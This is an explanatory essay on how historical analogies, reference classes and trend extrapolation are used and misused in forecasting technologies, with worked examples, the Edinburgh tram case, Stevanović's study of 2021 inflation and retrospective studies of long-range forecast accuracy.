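# When historical analogies mislead forecasts of unprecedented technologies

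## What does it mean to forecast a technology from history?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict whether and when a technology will exist, how well it will work, who will use it and what effects it will have. Much of the evidence comes from the past. Forecasters compare the new technology with an older one, count how often similar ventures succeeded, or extend a past trend.

A historical analogy is an argument that a new case will turn out like one or a few past cases because it resembles them. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the new one to make their outcomes worth counting. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome being forecast occurred. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as cost per unit, into the future.

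Suppose a household fuel cell has been on sale for five years and now costs £10,000, and an energy ministry wants to know whether a third of homes will have one in twenty years. (These figures are invented.) One official argues by analogy. Heat pumps also replaced the boiler and needed a trained installer, and they took thirty years to reach a third of homes, so fuel cells will probably miss the date. A colleague lists forty household appliances and finds that ten reached a third of homes within twenty-five years of launch, a base rate of 25%. A third person extrapolates the price, which has fallen by 8% a year, for another decade and gets £10,000 × 0.92¹⁰, or about £4,300. To forecast how many homes will have a fuel cell from that price, the ministry would also need to estimate how many households would buy one at £4,300.

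The analogy depends on one resemblance, so it fails if heat pumps spread slowly because a subsidy lapsed. Counting forty appliances avoids relying on a single comparison, but it groups together things as different as kettles and boilers. Extending the price trend requires no comparison with other technologies, but it assumes that whatever lowered the price for five years will keep lowering it for ten more.

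In practice people mix the methods. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky imagined an expert forecasting England's share of the world market in "personalized urban transportation systems" in the year 2000. No record of such a market existed, so they suggested starting from England's current share across various technologies (a reference class) and then adjusting for the long-run trend in England's position in world trade.

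### The inside view and the outside view

In that report, Kahneman and Tversky mainly examined why people so rarely forecast from the outcomes of similar cases. They distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot, from distributional information, which concerns outcomes in similar cases, such as how novels usually sell. They claimed that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and neglect distributional information even when they have it. For example, scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missing deadlines. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy.

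Forecasts based on plans are too optimistic partly because small risks add up. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent mishaps at 5% each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Someone who goes through the plan step by step finds each step likely to succeed and wrongly concludes that the whole plan is too. Kahneman and Tversky called this the internal approach and contrasted it with an external approach, which starts by asking how long such projects usually take. These became known as the inside view, forecasting from the details and causes of the case itself, and the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases. Some people have since used "outside view" for much looser habits of thought, which annoys others. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo,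 1993) traced over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which ties predictions to plans and scenarios.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the standard illustration, a story of Kahneman's. Kahneman belonged to a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools, and the members estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert to recall similar teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that this team was, if anything, slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum. The story is memorable because the expert had known the relevant history all along and had not used it. It is still thin evidence, since it concerns one project and a reference class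 that one person recalled on the spot.

Taking the outside view does not have to mean throwing the details away. In Kahneman and Tversky's procedure the forecaster keeps the hunch but shrinks it toward the class average, by an amount that depends on how good such hunches have been. Say that an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, that books of its type average 4,000, and that the editor could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. A rough index of predictability is then 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is

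4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The estimate ranges from the class average, when there is no predictability, to the editor's hunch, when predictability is perfect. Under a companion formula, if predictions correlate with outcomes at ρ, the range for the single case should be √(1 − ρ²) times the range for the class. At a correlation of 0.4 that is 92%, so a fair amount of insight into the case narrows the range by only 8%. Many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found this hard to believe. Kahneman and Tversky also acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the procedures systematically.

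They also suggested predicting a different quantity when technologies look too different to compare. An engineer estimating the cost of a novel product thinks about its peculiar parts. If asked by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget, the same engineer can look at overruns in quite different fields, because overruns depend on how realistic the planners were. People budget for bridges and computer systems in much the same way, even though the two have little physics in common.

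Flyvbjerg turned this into a method. The forecaster collects comparable past projects, works out the distribution of their overruns, and places the new project in it. In his data, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more in real terms than their planners had forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Seventy years of records showed no improvement. He blames both optimism and planners who deliberately understate costs to win funding. The forecaster hardly needs to know which is responsible, as long as the next project has planners of the same kind. The full distribution is more useful than the average because it shows how much to add for a given risk of overrun. By the figures in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), investors in a £4 billion British railway who accept an even chance of overrun should add £1.6 billion to the estimate, and those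 who accept only a 10% chance should add £2.7 billion.

### One tram line, three forecasts

All of this takes the reference class as given. An invented example shows what happens when it is not. A city plans its first tram line and budgets £500 million. Its finance office asks three consultants for the expected overrun, and each picks a sensible set of past projects. (The outcome here is an amount, so the average overrun does the job of the base rate.)

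| Reference class (invented figures) | Past projects | Average overrun | Expected final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban rail lines worldwide | 60 | 40% | £700 million |
| Tram lines in the same country | 12 | 20% | £600 million |
| Large projects run by this city's council | 8 | 75% | £875 million |

Nobody has made a mistake, because the new line is an urban railway, a tram in that country and a project of that council. Yet the highest forecast exceeds the lowest by £275 million, more than half the original budget. This is the reference class problem, in which one case belongs to many reference classes with different base rates and no rule determines which to use.

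The English logician John Venn (1866) described the problem of choosing a reference class in *Logic of Chance*. Every thing or event has an indefinite number of attributes, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. When one class contains another, as the class of men contains farmers, the choice is fairly easy, because the narrower class is preferable until it has too few members for useful statistics. The choice is harder when the classes only overlap. Venn imagined statistics in which nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira while nine out of ten consumptives benefit from it. Both figures can be true, but they support opposite predictions for a consumptive Englishman. Most people would give more weight to his illness than to his birthplace, and Venn agreed that this is how one would choose in practice. But he noted that such a judgment comes from outside the statistics,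 which means, in later terms, that choosing the class for an outside view requires some inside view.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that all probabilities are frequencies, advised basing a probability on the narrowest class with reliable statistics. In the chapter *Probability and Induction* of his *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he gave the example of a man of forty with tuberculosis, for whom the class is tubercular men of forty. He argued that using narrower classes makes predictions right more often. If an event happens in half the cases of a class, someone who always bets on it is right half the time. If that class is split into two equal parts, and the event happens a quarter of the time in one and three-quarters of the time in the other, someone who bets on the likelier outcome in each part is right 75% of the time.

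That is sound advice when the statistics exist. Records of other tram lines built by this council would settle the tram dispute, but this is the city's first. New technologies have this problem almost by definition, because no past case matches them exactly, and narrowing the class to closer matches leaves fewer cases.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects other accounts of probability as well as those that define it as frequency. More data does not fully solve the problem either. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish between estimating one individual probability and making many predictions at once. They argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem when making many predictions, but cannot solve it for an individual probability. A forecast about one new technology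 usually requires estimating an individual probability.

Working forecasters look at several reference classes. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues describe the training they gave volunteers in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. They told the volunteers to consider multiple reference classes before turning to the specifics of an event, and to average when they had several estimates from polls, models or experts. Averaging the three tram figures gives 45%, or £725 million. This is a reasonable hedge, but the equal weights are also a choice, and adding a fourth class would change the answer.

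Something close to the invented case happened in Edinburgh. In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) examined how the city's planners had allowed for overruns. British guidance gave a starting allowance of 44% for "standard" civil engineering and 66% for "non-standard". Data from a separate class of 46 rail projects implied that a 40% allowance would give an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% an 80% chance. The planners argued for "standard" because, they said, the other data did not reflect Britain's forty years of building light rail. The "standard" class turned out to consist of three road schemes. The planners then cut the 44% to 24%, citing good risk management, and by 2007 the final business case had a 15% allowance that supposedly gave 90% certainty. The tram overran by 52% in real terms.

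The rail class looks good in hindsight, since 52% falls between its 40% and 57%, though Flyvbjerg had helped to build that class and was not a neutral judge of it. But a single outcome cannot show which class was right, and the three road schemes' 44% was not far off either. The planners made a larger error afterwards, when they reasoned their way down to 15%. Any of the official allowances would have given Edinburgh a far bigger reserve. The Edinburgh tram was also where reference class forecasting was first used in practice, in 2004 for the planned Line 2, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013).

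### What "unprecedented" can mean

Trams are an old technology. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that a method based on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes.

A technology can be called "unprecedented" for several reasons, and each leaves forecasters without a different kind of evidence. The physical mechanism may be new, as with the atomic bomb, which drew its energy from splitting nuclei. Forecasters could not tell from chemical explosives how powerful such a weapon might be. The capability may be new even though the mechanism is familiar. People knew that hot air rises well before a balloon carried passengers, but they had no record of what people would do with a flying machine. Or only the combination may be new. The smartphone joined a telephone, a computer and a camera that shops already sold separately,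 so forecasters had a history of prices and sales for each part but not for the whole. Strictly, a technology is unprecedented only if its central mechanism or capability has no earlier instance, so a new combination qualifies only if it can do something that nothing before it could.

Even then, Venn's point about attributes applies. The atomic bomb was also a weapon, a secret government programme and a very large construction job, and there were earlier examples of all of those. Mellers and colleagues also mention the view that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the class. So everything has precedents in some respects but not in all, and a precedent matters only if the shared feature is related to the outcome in question.

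Kahneman and Tversky were not entirely consistent about this. They called some forecasts "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record to draw on, and gave two examples: the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. But nuclear power stations were already running in 1977, and other energy sources had long histories of demand. An analyst could have found a reference class for nuclear demand by the method they recommend in the same report for England's market share, though even a good class might have given a bad forecast. The leukaemia date is harder to forecast this way because it depended on a discovery that nobody had made.

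They also considered the objection that matters most for novel technologies, that a forecaster who always moves toward the class average will almost never predict something exceptional. They accepted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional, and that in most situations the harm from those errors outweighs the benefit. This reply is weaker where missing an exception would be far worse than a false alarm. In Reichenbach's everyday example, a one-in-three chance that a friend will arrive by train is reason enough to go to the station, even though the friend probably won't be there.

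### Four things to forecast

The difference between nuclear demand and a leukaemia cure is partly a difference in what the forecaster is trying to predict. Technology forecasts have four targets:

- **Arrival:** whether and when someone makes the technology work at all.
- **Performance and cost:** how well it works, and at what price, at a given date.
- **Adoption:** how many people or firms use it, and how soon.
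- **Consequences:** what its use does to everything else, from wages to wars.

The date of the leukaemia cure is a question about arrival, and nuclear demand is one about adoption. Flyvbjerg's overruns belong under cost.

Forecasting a technology's arrival, cost, adoption and consequences requires different records. A technology that does not yet exist has no price history, so a forecast of its arrival has to draw on other inventions or the underlying science. Once it is on sale, each year adds a data point on cost, and forecasters can extrapolate the trend. Sales figures and household surveys track adoption and allow comparison with earlier products. Consequences are the hardest to measure, because they depend on what people do with the technology and because historians still argue about what past technologies caused.

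A forecaster can be right about one target and wrong about another. In the fuel cell example, the ministry could predict the price to the pound and still be badly wrong about the number of homes, if households disliked having a fuel cell in the kitchen. It could also predict the number of homes correctly and never consider what would happen to the companies that supply the electricity grid.

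## When do analogies help a forecaster, and when do they mislead?

Philosophers have studied what makes an analogy a good argument, mostly with examples from science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form, in which a source case and a target case share some known features, the source has a further feature, and so the target plausibly has it too.

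In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy that there might be life on other planets. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons, so Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that creatures live there. But nobody had shown a connection between having moons and having inhabitants.

An extra similarity can weaken an analogy, even though textbooks often say that similarities strengthen analogies and differences weaken them. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so this extra similarity weakens the argument.

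### Causes before resemblances

The philosopher Mary Hesse (1966) set three requirements for analogies in science. First, the familiar case and the new case must share observable properties. Second, those properties must be causally related, in the familiar case, to the feature that the argument carries over, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation holds in the new case. Third, no known difference between the cases may affect the properties and causes that are essential in the familiar one. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a flowing fluid, but that analogy failed the third requirement when they discovered that heat is not conserved.

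The causal requirement is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, without knowing why they would. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including a sulphurous smell. He noted that points attracted the laboratory electricity and called for an experiment.

Paul Bartha's version (2010) is more flexible. Someone making an analogy first states how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the source case, whether by a cause, a mathematical proof or some other definite relationship. They then ask whether the same connection could hold in the target case. If even one known difference breaks that connection, the analogy fails, however many similarities there are.

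By Bartha's standard, the official who expects household fuel cells to spread as slowly as heat pumps must explain why heat pumps took thirty years. If the reason was a shortage of trained installers, the ministry can find out whether ordinary gas fitters could install fuel cells after a short course. If they could, the analogy fails, even though both machines heat houses and replace boilers.

The discovery of the painkiller meperidine illustrates the criteria. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, that might relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects. The similarities had a plausible causal link to the predicted effect, because a drug's structure affects what it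 does in the body and the curled tails suggested that meperidine acted much as morphine did. Nobody knew of a difference between the two drugs that would break this link. Tests on animals and then on people showed that meperidine was an effective painkiller.

When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials decided that Milford Haven in Wales was the most comparable site and looked no further, according to a working version of *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004). The sites may well have been alike, but the officials assumed Milford Haven was safe before it had operated long enough to show that. In 1996 the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Forecasters of new technologies can easily repeat this mistake, because the closest precedent is often a recent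 one whose consequences are still unknown.

Even a good analogy usually supports only a modest conclusion. In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran points out that analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, and that people typically use them when they don't yet understand a subject well enough for anything better. Franklin and Schaumann could treat their analogies as reasons to run a test, but someone forecasting a technology thirty years ahead has no quick way to test the forecast.

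### How surface likeness sways judgment

People often let irrelevant similarities influence their judgment. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary college players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In another study, 42 political science undergraduates recommended how to resolve an invented international crisis, and irrelevant similarities to past events influenced their advice. The samples are small, but the coaches and sportswriters judged players for a living.

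Governments may reason in the same way when the stakes are far higher. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) uses interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to explain why the United States went to war in Vietnam. Khong argues that leaders use analogies to decide what to do as well as to justify it, and that three analogies can account for the American choices: the Korean War, the concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. In *Afghanistanization*, Hornstein (2021) applies Khong's ideas to the Obama administration's comparison of Afghanistan with Vietnam, and writes that superficial similarity is one way decision makers select analogies. Studies of a few wars can't show how often this leads to bad decisions, because there may be fewer disasters to study when officials reason well from history.

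Kretz and Krawczyk (2014), however, recorded economics experts in scientific discussion for *Expert analogy use in a naturalistic setting* and found, as earlier researchers had, that they seldom drew superficial analogies. This is compatible with Gilovich's results because the economists came up with their own comparisons in a field they knew, whereas Gilovich planted the resemblances. A forecaster who picks up a comparison such as "the new internet" from a headline is more like Gilovich's students than like the economists.

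### Making experts list their analogies

Green and Armstrong suspected that people who forecast by analogy find one case that supports the answer they already favour and then stop looking. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), they tested a procedure meant to prevent this. An administrator describes the situation to a group of experts. Each expert lists as many analogies as they can, notes the similarities and differences, and scores each analogy from 0 to 10 for similarity. The expert also picks which possible outcome of the current situation best matches what happened in each analogy. The administrator then uses a fixed rule to derive a forecast. In this study, the rule was to use the outcome matched to the expert's highest-scoring analogy.

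They tried it on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, each with three to six possible outcomes. The working version gives the results for each conflict.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts correct | Structured analogies correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile telecoms takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Athletes' pay demand | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
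| Investment in new technology | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| New retail arrangement | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Two countries' water dispute | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **32%** | **46%** |

Unaided experts forecast barely better than chance. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, a pattern that would arise by luck about 4% of the time. Even so, more than half of the forecasts made with them were wrong.

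Experts who listed two or more analogies gave information that led to correct forecasts 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who listed one. Analogies from the expert's own experience, or that of someone close to them, led to 49% accuracy, compared with 37% for analogies from third-party accounts. Accuracy reached 60% when experts had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others, and collaborating with colleagues made no difference.

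The experts also used their own analogies poorly. In 22 cases an expert's forecast contradicted the analogies they had given, and only 25% of those forecasts were right, whereas the mechanical rule would have got 45% right.

The 60% figure is the least secure, because it comes from only 23 forecasts and nobody randomly assigned experts to have two analogies and direct experience. People who can recall several such cases may know more, and might have done well with any method. The gap between 32% and 46% is better evidence for the procedure, but it comes from only eight situations.

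Green and Armstrong thought the method might help outside conflicts, wherever situations are complex and experts can find several analogies. Technology is harder to forecast this way. The experts in the study chose from a short list of outcomes that did not specify timing, which is a large part of technology forecasting. Pay disputes and takeovers are common, so it is fairly easy to find someone who has lived through two of them, but hardly anyone has direct experience of two inventions comparable to nuclear power. People in a new dispute also tend to want much the same things as people in old ones, whereas a new machine's performance depends on physics and engineering that may have no counterpart in the older case.

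The conflict most like a technology forecast concerned a manufacturer deciding how many plants to build for an expensive new technology. Forecasts using structured analogies were right 38% of the time, compared with 36% for unaided experts and 33% for chance. This is not encouraging, but with only eight structured forecasts it shows little either way. If the method works for technology forecasts, it will probably help most with predicting adoption, which depends on decisions by buyers and firms, and least with predicting whether an invention will work.

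### Why past building projects predict new ones

Reference class forecasting, Flyvbjerg's method of correcting cost estimates using the overruns on past projects, requires many past cases, but none of them has to match the new project closely. According to *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, the main difficulty is collecting enough similar projects with accurate cost records.

The method works because much the same process causes each overrun. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement, and the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* adds economic incentives to see projects go ahead. These causes are all still present when a different road comes up for approval. Bartha's two conditions therefore hold for the class as a whole: there is a known connection between how people plan projects and how much they overspend,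 and a new road rarely gives any reason to think that connection no longer holds. Forecasts based on past overruns would be too high if planners had been learning from them, but Flyvbjerg found no sign of that.

It also helps to have plenty of cases. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2017) compared 25 of the city's road projects with 863 similar ones. Forecasters of a really new technology don't have that many earlier examples to draw on.

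Planners adopted the method before there was much evidence that it worked. Britain made it standard for transport projects in 2004, and Flyvbjerg reports that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) later found that Britain, which used the method, beat its target for the probability of finishing projects within budget by 12%, while the United States fell short of its own target by 17%. This is decent evidence that the method corrects underestimates, but the two countries differ in other ways, and any method that enlarges budgets makes it easier to stay within them.

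### The quarrel over "outside view"

Results like these gave the outside view a good reputation, and people began to use the name for other things. In 2021 some people who discuss AI forecasts argued for dropping the term, complaining that it had come to cover trend extrapolation, deference to experts, averaging several methods, adjusting an estimate for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. Each of these can be reasonable, but the research that made the outside view respectable was mainly about reference classes, and it doesn't support a hunch just because someone calls the hunch an outside view.

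The critics particularly disliked the argument that an event is unprecedented, so forecasters must rely on the outside view to predict it. They thought this was backwards, since an outside view needs past instances. They wanted forecasters to name the method they were actually using, such as "reference class", "expert opinion" or "intuition". They also had a good test for telling a reference class from an analogy. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than those members differ from one another, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy.

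The best reply is that most of these habits rely on how similar cases or claims turned out, without a causal model of the case at hand. People probably do too little of this, because a causal story is more satisfying to construct and more impressive to tell. For example, some people argued that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached an insect's computing power, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive with human-level computing power. But earlier writers had formed the same impression of much weaker machines, and one dated insect-level intelligence to the 1970s. That history was a reason to be wary of the argument, even for someone who could find no flaw in it.

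Defenders also argued that good forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments had many reference classes to choose from and handled the choice well. This is only mildly reassuring about new technologies, because the tournament questions were mostly about near-term political events. Both sides wanted forecasters to say exactly which comparison they were making. One defender liked the suggestion to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", which at least implies that there are others. For new technologies the critics have the better case, because there are so few precedents that the choice of comparison can determine the forecast.

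### When the pattern has run out

A reference class with a solid record can still mislead if whatever produced the record has stopped. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes three cases where AI forecasting agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, made this mistake on 2025 questions.

In one case, the European Union had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. When asked whether the EU would amend them again between mid-October and the end of the year, the agent gave a 95% probability in both of its runs. No amendment came until March 2026. The September package had been a complete overhaul, timed to a deadline in mid-October, and after that there was nothing left to prepare for. In its notes, the agent mentioned both the deadline and the possibility that the package had reduced the need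 for further action, but it still based its forecast on the pattern of earlier amendments.

Another agent gave an 85% chance that Argentina's peso would fall at least 8% by the end of the year, because it had already fallen 6.5% in five days. That fall was a panic before an election. The peso rallied about 10% the day after the vote and ended the year down about 5%. For New York's mayoral election, an agent gave only a 25% chance that turnout would reach 1.3 million, since no mayoral election had reached that figure since 2001. But this race was competitive, unlike those earlier ones, and 2.2 million people voted.

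FutureSearch found these cases by looking through bad forecasts, so they can't show how often the problem occurs. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong on about one in twenty forecasts made with 95% confidence. The company's impression is that its agents more often trust old patterns too much than too little. In all three examples, a forecaster who asked what had caused the pattern could have seen a reason for it to end.

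The American inflation of 2021 shows the opposite problem, in which a long record of calm years hid a few relevant ones. Consumer prices rose at an annualised average of 6.93% that year. Professional forecasters surveyed during the year expected 3.89% on average, even though they could see prices rising. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming*, argues that the main problem was the years used to train forecasting models.

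His basic model predicts inflation in month *t*, written y, from the month before:

yₜ = α + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁,

where ε is the unpredictable part of each month's inflation and α, ρ and θ are numbers estimated from past data. After the first month, the forecasts drift towards a long-run level of α / (1 − ρ). Using data from 1960 to 2020, Stevanović estimates α at 0.49 and ρ at 0.86, which gives 0.49 / 0.14 = 3.5%. Only 96 of those 732 months, or 13%, fall in the high-inflation years 1973–1980, so the calmer months dominate the estimates. Using only 1973–1980, α is 0.83 and ρ is 0.90, and the long-run level becomes 8.3%.

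Stevanović tested four ways of giving the 1970s more influence, using only data available in December 2020.

| Method | Average forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|
| Full history, uncorrected | 3.52% |
| Add the model's average errors from 1973–1980 | 5.00% |
| Estimate the model on 1973–1980 only | 6.19% |
| Add the model's errors from February 1978 to January 1979 | 6.83% |
| Give more weight to months when oil prices were rising at a similar rate | 7.82% |
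| **Actual inflation** | **6.93%** |

More sophisticated models did not solve the problem. Five machine-learning methods with access to about 128 economic series averaged 3.00%, worse than the simple model. A model designed to adapt to change averaged 1.73% because it had adapted to the falling prices of 2020.

The 6.83% looks better than it is, partly because large monthly errors cancelled out. That method forecast 8.28% for August, when the actual figure was 3.41%, and 4.65% for October, when it was 11.51%. The result also depended on the choice of years. Of 56 alternative periods for re-estimating the model, 34 gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. The oil-price method, which selects its own years, failed to predict inflation excluding food and energy, forecasting 2.21% when the actual figure was 5.34%.

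Hindsight is the larger worry, because Stevanović ran these tests after the event. But he says that in May 2021, having lived through hyperinflation in Yugoslavia, he used the 1970s to produce forecasts far above any others then available. Older Americans may also have drawn on experience. In February 2021, those over 60 expected inflation of 4.0% and those under 40 expected 3.0%, although a smaller gap existed before the pandemic.

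Stevanović argues that the resemblance to the 1970s was visible in December 2020, because supply chains were under extreme pressure, oil prices were recovering fast and interest rates were low. These were plausible causes of inflation, so the analogy does well by Bartha's standard. But he concedes that the corrections worked because 2021 turned out to resemble the 1970s, and that nobody has a systematic way to choose the right precedent. He rejects the 2008 financial crisis as a guide to inflation because demand collapsed then and inflation fell. Yet he and two colleagues had used it to forecast the pandemic recession, so even within a single event, the best precedent for output was not the best one for prices.

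## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

We can't learn how often forecasts come true from a single example, such as Stevanović's forecast of inflation in 2021, but most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on such examples. Muehlhauser (2019) observed in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that people who think it feasible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while people who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly.

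A list of embarrassing or brilliant forecasts is not evidence of how often forecasts come true, because anyone could compile either list whatever the true rate was. Suppose experts published 10,000 forecasts in the last century. Even if 80% came true, there would be 2,000 failures from which to pick twenty embarrassing ones. A 20% success rate would likewise leave 2,000 successes from which to pick twenty brilliant ones. Estimating the rate requires choosing a set of forecasts without regard to how they turned out, then scoring all of them. Only a handful of people have tried this for forecasts more than ten years ahead.

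### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002) checked the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* Eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds independently graded each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the hundred forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

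The averaging was a little crude. If six of the eight judges gave a forecast a 2 and the other two gave it a 5, it would average 2.75 and fail, although three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true. But Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, doubted that a better method would change the overall results much.

The judges gave some of their best grades to the forecasts that businesses would use computers pervasively and that people would receive satellite broadcasts at home. They gave some of their worst to the forecasts of human hibernation lasting months or years and of mining with nuclear explosives. Quoting only a few items from Kahn and Wiener's list could therefore make their forecasts look very accurate or very inaccurate.

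Accuracy also varied by field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright thought this was because computing already had sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967.

Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than 45%. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to happen, or only that they thought 90 to 95 of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the book next lists 25 "less likely" innovations on which Kahn and Wiener would have bet at odds between 1:5 and 5:1. Odds of 5:1 correspond to a probability of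 83%, so each of the hundred "very likely" innovations should have had a higher probability than that.

A standard way to score probabilities, the Brier score, takes the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages the results. Lower is better. If Kahn and Wiener put 90% on every item and 45% of them happened, their score is

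0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.45.

On this reading, the forecasts did worse as statements of probability than putting 50% on every item, which takes no knowledge and would have scored 0.25. They may still have contained a good deal of insight, because the forecasters had to pick items such as satellite television from the thousands of things that engineers might have built. Whether 45 out of a hundred is a good score depends on how surprising the items were in 1967, and nobody asked other experts at the time how likely each one was.

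### Trends against experts

In a larger study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast influenced its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon (how far ahead the forecast looked) had a statistically significant influence. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Expert forecasts had the highest number of predicted events that eventually happened, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, but the researchers could not explain why from their data.

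Their work grew out of an analysis of 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. Muehlhauser later commissioned the same firm to study forecasts at least ten years ahead, on population, energy and the economy as well as technology. In the resulting study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), the firm's researchers took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and could establish what had happened for 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

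| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

(Two other categories had fewer than ten forecasts each.)

The gap between measured trends and expert forecasts in Mullins's table is much too large to be luck, but it may have little to do with method. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The measured-trend forecasts came from three documents. Forecasts in a NASA report on space succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 43% in a United Nations report on urban and rural populations and 20% in a United Nations report on farming. The spread among those three documents is wider than the spread among the five methods. The table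 therefore compares a few groups of authors writing about different subjects, and projecting the growth of cities is a different task from predicting an invention.

The RAND experts' forecasts were also vaguely worded. For example, they expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, which could describe the bazooka, a weapon dating from 1942. The events on their list that happened came on average six years sooner than predicted. However, only about a third of the events had happened, compared with two-thirds for measured trends. This goes against the earlier conclusion that experts are the best judges of whether something will happen.

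Mullins estimated that random guessing would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method beat it. The results don't support that conclusion for the experts, whose success rate was 17% after Mullins removed outliers. The statistical test showed only that this was not significantly worse than guessing. The 21% estimate is also probably too high, because Mullins assumed that every predicted event would happen within 59 years, and barely more than half of them had happened. Muehlhauser, who paid for the study, did not find the comparison with guessing convincing.

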